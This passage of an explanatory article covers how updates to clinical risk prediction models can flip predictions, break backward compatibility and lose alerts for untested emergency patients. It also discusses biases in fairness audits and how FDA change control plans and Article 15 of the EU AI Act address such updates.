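They also counted how often an update flipped a prediction between high and low risk, which happened to between 0% and 7% of predictions. Flips were more common among older children, girls and patients from households with lower income or education, but the differences were small. Patients were classed as unstable if their prediction flipped repeatedly, or once in a short record. This applied to 5.2% of girls and 4.2% of boys, a difference of two or three people in a sample of this size.

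Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk prediction models using deep learning*, found that training the same model repeatedly on the same records could give individual patients significantly different results. In the diabetes study, models with nearly equal accuracy disagreed on about 20% to 32% of predictions, so choosing among them could affect more patients than the updates did.

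The flip rate includes both flips that correct an error and flips that cause one. A hospital needs to count the two separately to judge an update.

### A score for backward compatibility

An update is backward compatible if it preserves what the old model got right. This matters to doctors who have learned when to rely on the model, because the updated model may make new errors in the cases where they trust it. Siddappa and colleagues measure compatibility with a score that Ötleş and colleagues proposed in 2023. The score is based on how a model ranks pairs of patients. In the following invented example, two patients need admission and three can go home.

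| Patient | Outcome | Old risk | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Admitted | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Q | Admitted | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| R | Sent home | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| S | Sent home | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| T | Sent home | 0.3 | 0.7 |

There are six pairs with one patient from each outcome. The old model ranks the admitted patient higher in four of them, so its AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. The new model does so in five, for an AUC of 0.83. But it now ranks Q below T, a pair the old model had right. The compatibility score, written Cᴿ, is

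Cᴿ = pairs that both models order correctly / pairs that the old model orders correctly = 3/4 = 0.75

The update also corrects both pairs that the old model had wrong, so its correction rate is 2/2, or 1. If there are no ties, the two rates determine the new AUC:

new AUC = old AUC × Cᴿ + (1 − old AUC) × correction rate

Here this gives 0.67 × 0.75 + 0.33 × 1 = 0.83. Very different combinations of broken and corrected pairs can produce the same AUC. An update that raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.85 might break none of the old model's correct pairs, or it might break 19% of them and correct every wrong one. A locked model always has a perfect compatibility score but corrects none of the wrong pairs.

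### Patients who have not been tested

Siddappa and colleagues used the score to study 78,475 visits to one emergency department. Their original model used triage information, such as age, and vital signs, such as heart rate, three hours after a patient arrived. They then compared two updates. One retrained the model on the same kinds of input. The other added laboratory results, which were available for 83.4% of visits, and a marker for whether a patient had any.

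Each version flagged the 20% of visits with the highest risk. The table shows what share of the patients who were later admitted had been flagged. The last column shows a repair that uses separate alert thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results.

| Admitted patients on the list | Ordinary retraining | Laboratory results added | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
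| With laboratory results | 37.5% | 41.6% | 39.8% |
| Without laboratory results | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| Without results, second hospital | 22.6% | 4.9% | 22.4% |

Adding laboratory results raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.802. A typical test set included 889 admitted patients without results, and the list caught about 38 of them, down from 167. For each one it lost, it gained about three admitted patients who had results. The second hospital's data came from 100,000 emergency stays, and the researchers wrote down their predictions before training any models on it.

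The update also changed the order of untested patients relative to one another, although it had no new measurements for them. The main models were linear, so each patient's score was a weighted sum. The laboratory part of that sum was the same for all untested patients, so only changes in the weights on the old inputs could reorder them. The weight on age fell from 0.55 to 0.41, probably because older patients had tests more often and the results now supplied some of the information that age had supplied before.

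Suppose heart rate has a weight of 0.40, and all inputs are scaled so that their average is zero. Under the old weights, an untested patient with a scaled age of 1 and an average heart rate scores 0.55, while another of average age with a scaled heart rate of 1.2 scores 0.48. The update lowers the first patient's score to 0.41, which ranks that patient below the second even though neither patient has changed. The update reversed 5.7% of all pairs of untested patients that the original model had ordered correctly, compared with 4.0% for ordinary retraining.

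Most of the loss from the list came from untested patients moving down as a group, and little came from that reshuffling. They moved down because the model learned that a patient without tests is probably at lower risk, which is correct on average. Only 22.7% of untested patients were admitted, and the update predicted 26.7%, closer than the 33.9% predicted after ordinary retraining. However, the update was no better at identifying which untested patients were sick, so those who needed a bed moved down with the rest.

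Preventing forgetting did not solve the problem. In one version, the researchers froze the original model and trained only an added part for the laboratory data. The untested patients stayed in the same order, so the compatibility score for pairs of them was perfect. The list still included only 7.3% of the untested patients who were admitted, because tested patients moved above them. Training the update to be more compatible raised that share to 11.3%.

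Separate thresholds worked better because they reserved a share of the list for untested patients, equal to their share after ordinary retraining. But at the first hospital, the list made with separate thresholds flagged 11.7% of untested Black patients who were admitted, compared with 14.2% after ordinary retraining. The threshold sets how many untested patients get an alert, but the model still determines which ones. A hospital also has to decide what share is right, since the share after ordinary retraining may have been unfair.

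These updates were simulated, so the results show missed alerts, not injuries. Admission is partly a doctor's decision, and doctors may order tests because they already expect to admit someone. The loss was smaller when the model predicted intensive care or death. A list of the top 5% included 22.7% of untested patients with those outcomes, compared with 30.7% after ordinary retraining. That comparison used only about 24 such patients per test set at the first hospital, but the loss was similar in the second hospital's larger sample.

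### Errors in the audit itself

A hospital can keep the locked model running in the background and compare it with the updated one on the same new patients. Ceross and Zhu (2026) show in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* that this comparison can still mislead if it measures gaps between groups.

In one of their examples, the locked model detects 50% of cases in both groups, so the true gap is zero. The updated model detects 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so updating has widened the gap by five percentage points. The audit tests 500 patients in the group with the higher rate and 2,000 in the other. Even for the locked model, the two measured rates will differ slightly by chance. These differences do not cancel, because the audit records the size of a gap but not its direction. The locked model therefore appears to have an average gap of about two points, and the audit finds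 an average increase of only about three. Repeating the audit over more periods makes the result look more certain but does not remove this bias.

An audit's conclusion can also depend on the statistical method. Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 simulated audits and calculated the margin of uncertainty in two ways from the same data. Switching methods raised the number of correct firm conclusions from 78 to 376, but also raised the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. Of those 43, 13 were that updating had reduced the gap. They also point out that a gap can narrow because the model has become worse for the group it used to serve better, so an audit should report each group's results.

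### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, changing an authorised medical device can require a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer obtain approval for planned changes in advance. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should have three parts:

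- The description of modifications lists what the manufacturer intends to change.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change. In an earlier version of the guidance, the FDA divided this part into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

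The plan can cover automatic or manual updates and apply to every copy of a device or only to one hospital or patient, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). The changes must stay within the device's intended use. A change outside the plan still needs a new application, as do most changes to the plan itself. The impact assessment must include the risk of bias. The guidance's recommendations apply to AI devices that go through the FDA's main routes to market, not to a model that a hospital uses without such a review.

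Before this version of the guidance, *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer than 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had a reported update through retraining on new data.

A good plan could catch forgetting by committing the manufacturer to test every new version on a fixed set of older cases. It might also catch error amplification, depending on the test data. If false alarms have turned into recorded deaths, a test on recent hospital records makes the model look better, and the update passes. A test on records from before the model's deployment could reveal a rising false positive rate. But those records become outdated, so a manufacturer might reasonably prefer recent ones.

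The update with laboratory results could also pass, because the AUC improved and the list caught more patients overall. The manufacturer would have to describe the new input. An impact assessment that compared results by race or sex might miss the problem, because untested patients lost alerts in every such group. To find it, someone would have to compare patients with and without tests.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

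Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. If such a system continues to learn after it goes on the market or into use, its developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

This duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments to the Act had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

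The duty in Article 15 is aimed at loops like error amplification. A developer would have to look for such a loop even if every measure of accuracy was improving. But the article does not prescribe a test, and a developer who does not know which predictions doctors acted on may be unable to find the loop.

The wording leaves two gaps. It concerns biased outputs, which describes false alarms better than correct ones. A correct alarm that saves a patient is not biased, but it can also spoil the training data. It is also unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if it stays locked between yearly updates by its developer. Such a model could go through the same loop more slowly.

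The duty on feedback loops would not have caught the loss of alerts for untested patients, because that loss happened in a single update without any loop. Ceross and Zhu cite two more relevant parts of the Act. Article 9 requires risk management throughout a system's life, and Article 72 requires monitoring after it goes on the market. Monitoring could reveal that the list was missing untested patients if the developer measured results for those patients separately.
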